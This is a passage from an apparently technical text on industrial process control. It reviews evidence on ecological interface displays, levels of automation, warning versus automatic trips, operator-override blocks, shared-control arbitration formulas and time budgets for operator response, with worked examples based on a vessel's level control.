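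The diagnosis result is the most useful part of this evidence. The memory result is less surprising, because people using the physical display had never seen the functional variables and would have had to work them out. The correlation could mean either that remembering those variables improved diagnosis or that better diagnosticians paid more attention to them. Participants also only watched the plant, so the experiment didn't test whether either display helps people control it from day to day.

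Analysis can establish that a relation is true of the plant, but only a trial can show whether operators use it. Experiments should therefore test a display's content as well as its form, although Vicente and Rasmussen wrote in 1990 that they should test the form and that analysis alone should settle the content.

### Trials with professional operators

*Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) tested ecological displays with professional operators on an industrial simulator. One version was based on an analysis of the plant alone, and another added information about the operators' tasks. Operators using the first version completed trials faster than those using conventional displays.

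*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial that tested six licensed crews from a boiling-water nuclear reactor on a full simulator of their plant. The trial compared ecological displays with computer versions of the plant's original panels and with improved versions that added small trend graphs and other graphics. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the researchers scored the turbine operators.

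Each crew worked through six scenarios and used each type of display in two of them. The plant's procedures covered the disturbance in only three of the six. The first alarm came 5 to 10 minutes into each scenario, and the crew then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the problem. An expert gave the operators points for taking actions that specialists had chosen beforehand. The researchers then adjusted the scores statistically for workload.

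The ecological displays had a clear advantage in only one of the four situations, the period before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. The combined effect of display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. Averaged over all conditions, the type of display made no significant difference (p = 0.41). Differences were negligible when a procedure applied and after the alarm in unfamiliar scenarios, where the researchers had expected the ecological displays to help most.

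A benefit limited to the minutes before an alarm could still be valuable. In our vessel, the high-level alarm might use the same false gauge and never sound, so the operator would have to notice the problem without it. But six crews are too few to rule out moderate benefits elsewhere or to measure this one precisely. The operators had years of experience of the plant but only about seven hours of training for the trial. The expert scored them while watching them work, so could see which display they were using.

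DURESS and the reactor trial both suggest that functional displays help operators with unfamiliar faults. Neither provides good evidence that the displays help when the plant is running normally, and the reactor trial found little difference even for faults that the procedures covered. This fits Vicente and Rasmussen's observation that experienced operators can often compensate for a poor display in ordinary conditions.

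A plant's own trial could copy the design of *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, a study on a later version of DURESS. The study lasted six months and included start-up, tuning, shutdown and both routine and unusual faults. At the end, participants switched displays. Such a switch helps show whether operators have learned how the plant works or have come to depend on a particular display.

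### Showing what the automation is doing

Operators also need to see what the automation is doing, because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. For the vessel's level controller, the display should show the active mode, the setpoint, the command to the valve and the measurements the controller is using. It should also show the valve's actual position, measured by a separate sensor.

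A display can warn operators early by showing how soon the controller will reach its limits. In the earlier example of a slowly growing leak, the outlet flow has fallen from 30 to 20 cubic metres an hour after five hours, although the level hasn't moved. The flow is still falling by 2 each hour, so the display could show that the operator has 10 hours to find the leak before the flow reaches zero and the controller can no longer hold the level.

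Confidence in an estimate is harder to display honestly. Suppose an estimator assumes that each gauge reading has a random error of about 2 cm. If it averages four independent readings, the average should have an error of about 2 ÷ √4 = 1 cm. But the estimator also assumes that the gauge is sound, so it would report the same 1 cm if the gauge were stuck 3 m too low. Labelling the level "accurate to 1 cm" would then make a false level more convincing.

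Designers can reduce this danger by showing what the stated confidence depends on. The display might show "accurate to 1 cm if gauge A is working" beside the unexplained flow. It should also warn the operator when the plant leaves the range of conditions in which engineers tested the model. Engineers should check the stated confidence against later measurements. If the estimator gives ranges that should contain the true level 90% of the time, about 90% of the readings from an independent gauge should fall within them.

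An operator might also benefit from feeling the automation's command. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, point out that people steering a system know what command they have just given, while supervisors usually see only the result. The command changes before the system has fully responded, so it can reveal the controller's target earlier. In the paper's computer simulation, estimating the target from the command and the visible response together, instead of the response alone, reduced the error from 0.66 to 0.46.

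They then tested ten people aged 20 to 26. An experimenter played the part of the automation, using a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets. The participants had to identify which target the cursor was following. In one condition they saw only the screen, in another they could also watch a joystick that moved with the experimenter's, and in the third they rested a hand on that joystick and let their hand move with it.

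| What participants had | Correct target, share of the time | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Screen and sight of the joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Screen and touch | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only between touch and sight, so the study did not establish that touch is better than having no access to the command. The comparison with sight also has problems. Participants practised with a hand on the joystick but without watching it, and some said that watching it distracted them. The experimenter followed the target less accurately in the sight condition, which made the target harder to identify. A clear graph of the command on the screen might have worked better than a moving joystick.

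The experiment is a reasonable argument for further research on touch, particularly for vehicles. But a process operator supervises many valves and can't hold a joystick for each one. Many valves also move so slowly that a graph of the past hour would probably be more useful than a sensation in the hand.

### Objections to ecological displays

An ecological display contains its designer's model of the plant, so it can also contain that model's errors. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge this, writing that "You have to trust the designer." In the shoelace example, the tension in the laces would help to diagnose a broken one, but nobody thought to include it. Vicente and Rasmussen reply that some relations, such as conservation of mass and energy, hold during any fault. They do, but a mass balance also needs a complete list of the pipes, and the display would be wrong if the designer forgot a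 drain.

A convincing but incomplete picture may be worse than none. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment in which people making management decisions did worse with a deliberately incomplete diagram than others did with none. In another study, people who estimated the chances of failure from a diagram of possible faults, including technical experts, tended to ignore the categories the researchers had left out. The "unexplained flow" on the vessel's display partly remedies this by reserving a visible place for whatever the designer missed. At Moerdijk, an energy balance that assumed no reaction might similarly have shown heat from an unknown source, if sensors had detected it.

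A failed sensor can corrupt everything the display calculates from it. If the vessel's inflow meter reads much too high, the funnel leans outwards, the predicted level rises and the display counts down to an overflow that won't happen. These three warnings seem to confirm one another, but they all depend on the same meter. On a conventional display the error would affect only one number, although an operator who used that number to calculate the balance would reach the same false conclusion.

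Designers should therefore keep the raw readings visible and show which instruments each calculated value depends on. When an operator selects the inflow meter, the display could highlight the funnel, the prediction and the forecast. Vicente and Rasmussen recognised in 1992 that sensor noise and model errors would make the relations seem slightly violated even when the plant is working normally, and they called for experiments on how well operators cope with this.

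Some quantities have no suitable sensor. In a boiler drum, for example, the measured water level can rise at first when the amount of water is falling. Engineers can sometimes calculate a corrected level that removes this misleading movement, and Vicente and Rasmussen cite work that did so for a process of this kind. The corrected level is easier to interpret, but it relies on another model that could be wrong.

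The evidence mostly suggests that even experts, who already know how the plant works, need such displays for unfamiliar faults. The theoretical experts gained most on DURESS, and the reactor operators who benefited were licensed professionals. Vicente and Rasmussen also cite an experiment by Erik Hollnagel in which control engineers often treated a process as if its parts were connected the way the display showed, even though they knew this was wrong.

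The weak benefit for novices is more worrying. Teaching people theory did not improve their control of the PLANT simulation, perhaps because they didn't know how to use the theory. A functional display presents it in a form operators can apply, but the DURESS result suggests that they still need to understand what the display shows. Managers should therefore budget for training as well as new screens.

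Researchers who use ecological interface design have become more critical of it. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2015) report in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* that their own and others' projects led to concerns about usability and to misconceptions about the approach. They expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrate on helping people think productively about a problem. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) found in a review that designers had applied the framework in different ways, so a successful trial of one ecological display is only limited evidence for another.

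van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, draw practical lessons from aviation. A designer has to decide which time span a display should support. A pilot avoiding a mountain needs to see how the aircraft will respond over the next few seconds, but that detail is irrelevant when planning a whole flight. Similarly, someone adjusting the vessel's outlet needs to see the valve respond within seconds, while someone deciding whether to stop the feed needs a forecast covering several hours.

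A display's content should also depend on what operators are expected to do about a fault. After a mechanical failure, pilots usually reconfigure the aircraft, find somewhere to land and leave the diagnosis to mechanics, so a detailed picture of the failed part may not help them much. A refinery crew that has to keep a process stable while finding a leak needs to see much more of the hierarchy.

Van Paassen and colleagues add that new aircraft displays must at first supplement the existing ones, because instruments and pilot training are heavily standardised. The same arrangement would suit a plant. If the old level gauge stays beside the new funnel, operators can fall back on the familiar gauge when the funnel is wrong, and engineers can record how often the two disagree and which one was right.

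## Deciding who acts when either may be wrong

A good display shows when a vessel's level gauge and flow meters disagree, but the operator or the automation still has to move a valve. The designer has to decide in advance which of them may do so, knowing that either could be wrong.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank ranked the ways to divide control between a person and a computer on a ten-level scale, which Inagaki gives in simplified form. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, such as cutting the vessel's inflow. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the operator, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the operator. The operator has the final say up to level 5. From level 6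 upwards, failing to respond has the same effect as agreeing, even if the operator is busy, confused or out of the room.

A single system can have different levels of automation for different jobs. A US National Research Council committee considering new air traffic control systems wanted computers to do most of the gathering and analysis of information, while human controllers kept making nearly all the decisions.

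The best level also depends on what the designer is trying to improve. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of a nuclear reactor's emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube, in which the coolant flow through a pipe has to be shut off. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 was fastest on average, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. But the operator was a computer model, and neither speed nor workload directly measures safety.

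### The dispute over final authority

Charles Billings of NASA and the human-factors researcher David Woods held that the human must always have final authority. In *Human-centered aircraft automation*, Billings (1991) wanted automation to be as effective a tool as possible for pilots "without compromising human authority". The argument is partly moral. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings saying that you can't hold air traffic controllers responsible for something over which they lack full authority. The argument is also practical, because computers can have faulty hardware, software errors and bad data, and a person may know something that no sensor measures.

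William Rouse objected that people need help most when they are overloaded, which is when they are least able to ask for it or supervise it. Anyone with enough attention left to instruct the machine could probably have done the job alone. Some combat aircraft therefore have a system that warns the pilot to pull up before a collision with the ground, and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond.

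Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine should sometimes be able to take authority without asking. Inagaki had reached a similar conclusion about engine failures during take-off. Pilots have a second or two to decide whether to stop or continue, the alert may be false, and the right choice depends on whether the aircraft has passed a certain speed. In Inagaki's mathematical model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below that speed, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot might hesitate.

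In the 1980s, Rasmussen and his colleague L. P. Goodstein thought that designers should stop trying to plan a response to every disturbance and instead give operators access to the models and computing tools behind the design. Operators could then work out a response on the designer's behalf.

This is a good answer when the operator has hours to use a model, as at Texas City, but it is less convincing when time is very short. Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested a display that told pilots to "Go" or "Abort" instead of reporting an engine failure for them to interpret. That display gives an instruction, so it isn't quite what Rasmussen and Goodstein had in mind. Still, decisions were more accurate when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer than when only the display was improved.

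Sharing models also doesn't determine what the machine should do if the operator has access to every model but does nothing. Inagaki and Sheridan used probabilities to address this question.

### Warning the operator or acting automatically

Inagaki and Sheridan developed their comparison for driving, using a case where the car ahead brakes hard and the driver hasn't reacted. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Either way, it must first detect the danger and then recognise that the driver is doing nothing. If these two steps succeed independently, with probabilities d and n, the computer responds correctly with probability d × n.

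Automatic braking then prevents the accident, on the assumption that the brakes work and are enough. A warning prevents it only if the driver also heeds the warning in time, which has probability h:

prevented by automatic action = d × n

prevented by a warning = d × n × h

Since h can't be more than 1, automatic action always prevents at least as many accidents as warnings do, but its false alarms can do more harm. If the computer mistakenly detects danger in a safe situation with probability f, it responds wrongly with probability f × n, whether it warns or acts. A false warning is an annoyance, while braking hard for no reason could cause a rear-end collision.

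The computer may also respond when the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, because a car can easily detect pressure on the brake pedal.

The same equations can describe a plant trip, which is an automatic shutdown. In our vessel, a trip would stop the inflow when the level became dangerously high. Inagaki and Sheridan give only symbols, so the following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any real plant. Suppose the machine detects danger with probability 0.95 and inaction with probability 0.98, and operators heed 70% of warnings. Automatic action would prevent

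0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%

of the accidents, and a warning would prevent

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.7 = 65.2%.

To decide between them, the designer also needs to know how often danger arises and what each error costs. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator is inactive in all of them, and the machine signals danger in 2% of safe situations. The operator is inactive in the safe situations too, because nothing needs doing. In a million situations the results would be:

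| | Automatic trip | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented, out of 1,000 | 931 | 652 |
| Accidents not prevented | 69 | 348 |
| False trips or false warnings | 19,580 | 19,580 |

The automatic trip prevents 279 more accidents but turns 19,580 false warnings into false trips, about 70 for each extra accident prevented. Automatic action is therefore worthwhile if an accident costs more than about 70 times the extra cost of a false trip over a false warning. If a false trip costs £100,000 more than a false warning, an accident would have to cost more than about £7 million.

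In general, if p is the proportion of situations that are dangerous, the break-even ratio is

(1 − p) × f ÷ (p × d × (1 − h)).

The machine's ability to recognise inaction does not affect the choice between a warning and a trip, because it changes the benefits and the false trips equally. An engineer making that choice would do better to measure how often danger arises, how often the signal is false and how operators respond.

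Two assumptions from driving may not hold in a plant. Braking nearly always makes a car safer, but a trip may not be the right remedy. In the Iberian blackout, automatically disconnecting generators made the overvoltage worse. If operators who heed a warning always choose the right remedy, an automatic trip loses its advantage once it is the right remedy in fewer than 70% of cases. A false trip can also be dangerous as well as wasting production, because the crew then has to restart the plant. The accidents at Moerdijk and Texas City both happened during start-ups.

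### How the answer changes

The break-even ratio depends heavily on how common danger is. The table keeps the other numbers as they were:

| Dangerous situations | Signals that are genuine | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 70 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 7,000 |

A competent operator has the same effect as a lower rate of danger. If the operator already deals with nine dangerous situations out of ten, only a tenth as many accidents are left for the machine to prevent, and the ratio rises from 70 to about 700. An automatic trip that is justified with a poor crew may therefore not be justified with a good one.

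The table also casts doubt on the 70% figure for heeded warnings. With one dangerous situation in 1,000, more than 95% of warnings would be false, and operators would soon learn to ignore them. If they heeded only 30% of genuine warnings, the break-even ratio would fall from 70 to 30, which would strengthen the case for acting automatically. If better displays and training raised that share to 95%, the ratio would rise to about 420.

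Reducing false signals helps most of all. Many plants have three sensors and trip only when at least two of them indicate danger. Suppose each sensor detects danger with probability 0.95 and gives a false signal with probability 0.02, and all three fail independently. The chance that at least two give a false signal together is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012,

while the chance that at least two detect a real danger rises to 0.993. The break-even ratio then falls from 70 to about 4. Three sensors on one blocked pipe would bring no such benefit.

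Waiting for more evidence also reduces false signals, but it leaves the operator less time to respond to a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan note that this delay is a particular disadvantage for warnings, because an automatic response needs less time.

### When the operator and the machine use the same sensor

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the machine's errors about the danger are independent of its errors about the operator. The assumption hardly matters with the numbers used here. The machine misses 5% of dangers and 2% of operator inaction, so it gets both right in 93% to 95% of cases, however the errors overlap.

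It matters much more if the machine and the operator tend to be wrong together, as they will be if both rely on one gauge. Suppose the gauge falsely reads normal in 4% of dangerous situations, so that the machine detects nothing and the operator does nothing. In the other 96%, the operator fails to act one time in ten. Out of 1,000 dangerous situations, the operator is then inactive in

40 + 96 = 136.

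The machine still detects 950 of the 1,000 dangers, but only 95 of the 136 in which the operator needs help. Its detection rate in those cases is 70% instead of 95%, and automatic action would prevent about 68% of the accidents instead of 93.1%. Testing the machine on all 1,000 dangers would not reveal this difference, so the test has to single out the situations in which operators fail to act.

A shared gauge also makes warnings less useful. Operators who can check a warning only against the gauge that triggered it can't tell a genuine warning from a false one. If they shut down the plant for 70% of genuine warnings, they will also shut it down for 70% of false ones. The warning then works like an automatic trip that is switched off at random 30% of the time.

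In that case a warning is never the best choice. With one dangerous situation in 1,000, a trip is worth having if an accident costs more than

0.999 × 0.02 ÷ (0.001 × 0.95) = 21

false trips. Above that figure, the operator only makes the trip less reliable. Below it, the plant would be better off with neither the trip nor the warning. Keeping a person in the decision improves safety only if the person has some independent way to tell when the machine is wrong, such as a second gauge, the flow meters or a colleague who can look at the vessel.

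### Acting for the operator and blocking the operator

So far the machine has done something the operator left undone. It could also stop the operator from doing something it classifies as dangerous. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) treats the first as a response to errors of omission and the second as a response to errors of commission.

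Inagaki and Sheridan illustrate blocking with a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. The computer can sound a warning, make the steering wheel stiffer or ignore the driver's steering for a while. The driver can override a stiffer wheel by pushing harder, so they call it soft protection. Ignoring the steering is an absolute block, which they call hard protection.

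An absolute block prevents the accident if the computer detects both the driver's action and the danger. A warning or an overridable block prevents it only if the driver also complies. All three are equally likely to be wrong, but a wrong warning is only irritating, a wrong overridable block takes some effort to overcome, and a wrong absolute block stops the driver from making a safe manoeuvre.

Detecting the action should be easier in a control room than in a car. A car has to infer, sometimes wrongly, that the driver is about to change lanes, for instance from glances in the mirror. A process operator usually sends a command through the control system, which can check it before the valve moves. Turning a valve by hand in the plant bypasses this check.

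No single kind of block suits every case. At Three Mile Island, a block that kept operators from cutting back the emergency pumps could have prevented most of the damage. But on the Tupolev in Moscow, an absolute block on the thrust reversers kept them from deploying when the pilots needed them.

Inagaki (2018) gives a driving example of the same problem in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, a Japanese essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error. An absolute block works well if the machine's judgement is guaranteed never to be wrong. But if a tanker full of petrol brakes suddenly just ahead and the driver can't stop in time, swerving into the next lane may be the lesser danger, even with a car approaching.

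#### What drivers accepted

In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) compared warnings, automatic action and no support in a driving simulator. Both kinds of support prevented accidents, and drivers accepted automatic action as long as it couldn't take them by surprise. According to Inagaki and Sheridan, the group's experiments also showed that drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept an absolute block on changing lanes, even though the block prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resent being stopped from doing what they want.

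Not every driving experiment has found this reluctance, and these experiments assumed the computer never made a mistake. Real operators would also remember the times it had wrongly blocked them.

An overridable block seems to be a natural compromise. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, found that it was effective, but that drivers who reasoned incorrectly under uncertainty could undo its benefit by overriding it. A plant operator who trusts a false gauge can likewise override a correct block.

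The most useful comparison comes from Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*. In one experiment, 40 drivers in four groups tried to change lanes when another car was in the way. All the hazards were within the system's ability to detect:

| Support | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 27 out of 40 |
| Overridable block | 10 out of 40 |
| Absolute block | 0 out of 40 |
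| Mixture of the two | 5 out of 40 |

In another experiment with 48 drivers, the system could not detect some of the hazards, such as a fast car coming from further back. There were 39 collisions out of 96 with the overridable block and 43 out of 96 with the absolute one. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the absolute block lost its advantage when its model of the road was incomplete. Drivers in both experiments had assumed the system was completely reliable.

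The mixed system used an absolute block only when the other car was in the driver's blind spot, and an overridable one when the driver could see it. It allowed more collisions than the absolute block alone, but its principle is sensible for plants. The case for an absolute block is strongest when the operator can't have any information that the machine lacks.

*Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) studied the mixed system with 42 drivers over a month. Without the system, the drivers crashed 77 times in 168 dangerous manoeuvres. With it, they crashed 26 times after reading a two-page description and driving with the system, 8 times after further training with pictures and sound, and never after practical training. The drivers were also becoming familiar with the hazards, and no group practised without the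 training, so we can't tell how much the training contributed.

At first, 9 of the 42 blind-spot manoeuvres ended in a crash despite the absolute block, apparently because drivers still controlled the car's speed. Similarly, blocking an operator from closing the vessel's outlet won't prevent an overflow if the operator can still increase the inflow.

#### Designing a block for a plant

A control system could hold a command that appears dangerous until the operator gives a reason or a colleague confirms it. It should show which measurement triggered the block, so that the operator can check that measurement against something else. Engineers should record every override and find out afterwards whether the operator or the block was right. If operators override the block as often when it is right as when it is wrong, the designer would do at least as well to remove either the override or the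 block.

Automation that blocks an operator's action must also make its resistance obvious. In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya after a pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abort the landing, then tried to land anyway. The autopilot treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and countered it. The pilot felt the aircraft resisting and pushed harder. The pilot and the autopilot both had authority over the same function and were using it for opposite purposes.

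Sometimes an operator's own commands show that something is wrong. When a Boeing 757 was about to hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, its pilots applied full power but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended during the descent. Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have retracted them automatically, because it is hard to imagine anyone wanting both at once. The automation could have detected that contradiction without a model of the mountain. A plant's control system could similarly detect that an operator is feeding a tower with its outlet shut, although this is a normal step in some start-ups.

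#### Relying on the machine too much

Regulators have worried that people will stop paying attention if a machine always steps in. In 2011 Inagaki reported that this concern had led Japan to treat automatic emergency braking as a way to reduce collision damage rather than prevent collisions. Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on such a system, because it acts only for a few seconds in an emergency. They would gain almost nothing by relying on it and would have no time to step in if it failed.

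This argument is weaker for a process plant. An operator filling a tank might gain an hour for other work by letting the high-level trip stop the filling. But a trip that acts regularly has become part of normal operation, and there may be nothing left to stop an overflow when it fails. Plant managers should therefore count how often each trip acts and investigate if the number rises.

### Giving the human more authority when the machine is uncertain

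A designer may not want to choose one arrangement for all conditions. An obvious alternative is to let the machine lead when it is confident and the person lead when it isn't. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, turned this idea into a formula. The person and the machine both send commands, and the system blends them:

final command = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × person's command.

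The machine's share of control, α, is 1 minus its probability of failure. If the machine has a 10% chance of failing, it gets 90%.

They tested the rule on a robot arm putting a peg into a hole that was not quite where the robot's model placed it. Working alone, the robot failed more often than it succeeded once the error exceeded 6 mm. With a person sharing control, it succeeded in all 70 attempts, with errors of up to 30 mm. The average time rose from 4.5 to 5.8 seconds. But one practised user did all the shared runs, and a camera showed that user where the hole really was, so the person's model was better than the robot's whenever the robot's error was large enough to matter.

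The formula contains nothing about the person's chance of being wrong. Suppose 30 cubic metres an hour enter our vessel, so the outlet flow should also be 30. The controller uses the flow meters and asks for 27, but estimates its own chance of failure at 40%. The operator trusts the false gauge and wants the outlet shut. The blended command is

0.6 × 27 + 0.4 × 0 = 16.2 cubic metres an hour.

The level would rise by (30 − 16.2) ÷ 5 = 2.8 m an hour. If the uncertain controller had kept full control, the level would have risen by only 0.6 m an hour.

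Blending can also fail when the two parties disagree about what is happening. Averaging two rough estimates of the same quantity can produce a better one. But if one party's diagnosis is a faulty gauge and the other's is a leaking vessel, a valve position halfway between their commands may be wrong for both. It is then better to choose one diagnosis or find an action that is safe under both.

Owan and colleagues also extend their rule to several independent causes of failure, but the extended formula is doubtful. It multiplies the probabilities of failure together and subtracts the result from 1. With two causes, each with a 10% chance, the machine would get 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of the control, more than it would get with only one cause. If either cause alone would spoil the task, the machine's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so its share should fall.

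Li, Bowman and Zhang (2020), in *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control*, found that earlier designers had followed contradictory rules. Some gave a robot more control as it approached its target, because the person's intended target was clearer by then, while others gave it less, because small errors in its position mattered more. They combined the two rules by multiplying the robot's confidence about the person's intention by its confidence in its ability to reach the target. The robot's share of control is then largest partway through the movement.

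In the simulations, this rule succeeded at least as often as the two older ones under all 36 combinations of uncertainty. But the simulated person always headed for the true target, though by a curved path, so any rule that gives way to such a person at the right moment will do well. The simulations didn't include a person confidently steering towards the wrong bolt.

A designer therefore needs to compare the machine's chance of error with the operator's under the conditions in which control would change hands. Suppose the operator is wrong 5% of the time in normal running and the machine 10%, but when a gauge fails, the operator is wrong 70% of the time and the machine 40%. A rule based only on the machine's uncertainty would give the operator control when the gauge fails, even though the operator is then more likely than the machine to be wrong.

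The operator may also be slow to take in the evidence that made the machine's assessment uncertain. A summary of one of Inagaki's projects in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, reports that most people in an experiment updated their beliefs with a sort of "inertia". An operator who has trusted a gauge all morning may keep trusting it after the automation has stopped using it.

The prediction test described earlier can give a rough error rate for operators on each type of fault, and the same simulator runs can give one for the automation. Neither rate will be precise for rare faults, but the designer usually needs to know only whether the operator or the automation is more likely to be right, and whether both depend on the same instrument.

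### Choosing an arrangement

The table below applies these comparisons to a plant. Its recommendations assume that the chosen party has enough time to act.

| Situation | Arrangement | What the designer should check |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has done nothing, and a false trip would cost little compared with an accident | The machine acts and then informs the operator | The cost of an accident exceeds the break-even ratio, and the action is safe in every likely state of the plant |
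| The operator has done nothing, and a false trip would be expensive or dangerous | The machine warns, then acts if the operator neither responds nor vetoes the action | Operators can check the warning against an independent measurement |
| The operator gives a dangerous command but may know something the machine doesn't | Overridable block | Operators override it more often when it is wrong than when it is right |
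| The operator gives a dangerous command and can't have better information than the machine | Absolute block | No plausible situation would make the command right, and the block uses independent sensors |
| The machine is uncertain, and operators do better than it on this type of fault | The operator takes control | Tests covered this fault, not just normal running |
| The machine is uncertain, and operators do worse than it on this type of fault | The machine keeps control within tight limits and alerts the operator | The limits keep the plant safe even if the machine is wrong |
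| Both rely on the same doubtful sensor | Take a cautious action that is acceptable under each explanation, such as a small cut in the vessel's inflow, and get an independent measurement | Someone has worked out the cautious action in advance |

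## Choosing when and how to hand over control

An operator who understands a fault better than the automation does may still be the wrong one to handle it, because a vessel could overflow before the operator works out what to do. The designer has to compare the time each needs to respond with the time available before the fault causes damage.

### Building a time budget

The time available runs from the start of a disturbance to the point after which no action can prevent harm. When 10 cubic metres an hour more enter the vessel than leave it, the level rises by 2 m an hour and fills the 6 m of empty height in three hours. If a valve upstream sticks wide open and the net inflow becomes 120 cubic metres an hour, the level rises by 120 ÷ 5 = 24 m an hour and the vessel overflows in 15 minutes.

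Detection, diagnosis, decision, action and the plant's response all have to fit into this time. In the table below, an alarm sounds when the false gauge and the mass balance differ by 10 cm. The operator's times are illustrative.

| Step | Level rising 2 m an hour | Level rising 24 m an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm detects the disturbance | 3 minutes | 15 seconds |
| The operator diagnoses it | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
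| The operator decides what to do | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The operator sends the command | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| The inlet valve closes and the level stops rising | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 31 minutes | About 28 minutes |
| Time until the vessel overflows | 180 minutes | 15 minutes |

The operator has about two and a half hours to spare in the first case and is 13 minutes too late in the second. A quicker alarm would hardly help. To meet the 15-minute limit, the operator would have to diagnose the fault and choose a response in under 12 minutes instead of 25.

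Diagnosis is also the hardest step to estimate. If most crews need 20 minutes but one in ten needs an hour, the designer should allow an hour. The crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to close the right valve, and a delay that long would have used up most of the available time even in the slow case.

The plant can take much longer to respond than it does here. If a reactor keeps heating up for ten minutes after the crew cuts the steam, the crew has to act at least ten minutes before the temperature would reach its limit.

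Detection needs an alarm because people are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, advises setting alarm levels so that operators have enough time to respond before the situation gets worse. For some faults no such level exists. If the vessel has an accurate gauge and a high-level alarm at 9 m, the operator has 30 minutes to respond in the slow case but only two and a half minutes in the fast one. To leave 20 minutes in the fast case, the alarm would have to be set at 2 m, which is below the normal level of 4 m, so it would sound constantly.

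In the slow case, the automation can warn the operator and leave the decision to them. In the fast case, the automation has to act first, but it doesn't have to solve the whole problem. Suppose that after one minute it partly closes the inlet valve and brings the net inflow back to 10 cubic metres an hour. The level has reached 4.4 m by then, and the remaining 5.6 m will take 2.8 hours to fill, which gives the operator time for the diagnosis.

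An automatic response to a false signal would also leave time to recover. If the automation shut the inlet completely by mistake, the vessel would take an hour to empty at an outflow of 20 cubic metres an hour. Failing to act on a real surge would leave 15 minutes to recover.

### Fast and slow failures

Bainbridge proposed a similar rule in 1983. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the automation should do it. If the process can safely continue for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down. But if a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

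For failures between these extremes, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised until they hardly need to think. They need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and designers need to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If the response requires more separate actions than a person can take in time, the automation should perform some of them.

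Operators may use a well-practised response on the wrong fault, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling. A response meant to gain time should therefore be safe whichever of several faults has occurred, as a small cut in the vessel's inflow is.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested how well people could keep faults from escalating in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest of three scenarios, a heat exchanger lost its cooling water, and only a worker out in the plant could repair it. The control-room operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time the researchers assumed the repair would be finished. The 87 participants in the analysis were mainly chemical engineering students.

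One group had an alarm system that picked out the important alarms, and another received all of them unsorted. The group with prioritised alarms kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002), and fewer of them let it reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). The second difference could be due to chance, because the researchers ran about 30 statistical tests on these two groups. In this scenario, "response time" meant how long participants kept the reactor going, so a longer time was better, although the paper's discussion treats it as a drawback. Prioritising the alarms made little difference in the two easier scenarios.

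### How many minutes safety rules allow

Crediting an operator's action in a safety analysis means relying on it to show that the plant stays safe. Nuclear regulators allow such credit only after a minimum time. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, gives as examples 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. Designers have to justify and validate the times for their own reactor, and show that the staff would have the training, written procedures, information and working conditions they need.

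These figures apply to conservative analyses, which deliberately make unfavourable assumptions. When analysts study how the normal control systems would cope with a common disturbance, the IAEA allows them to use realistic estimates of how long operators take to act.

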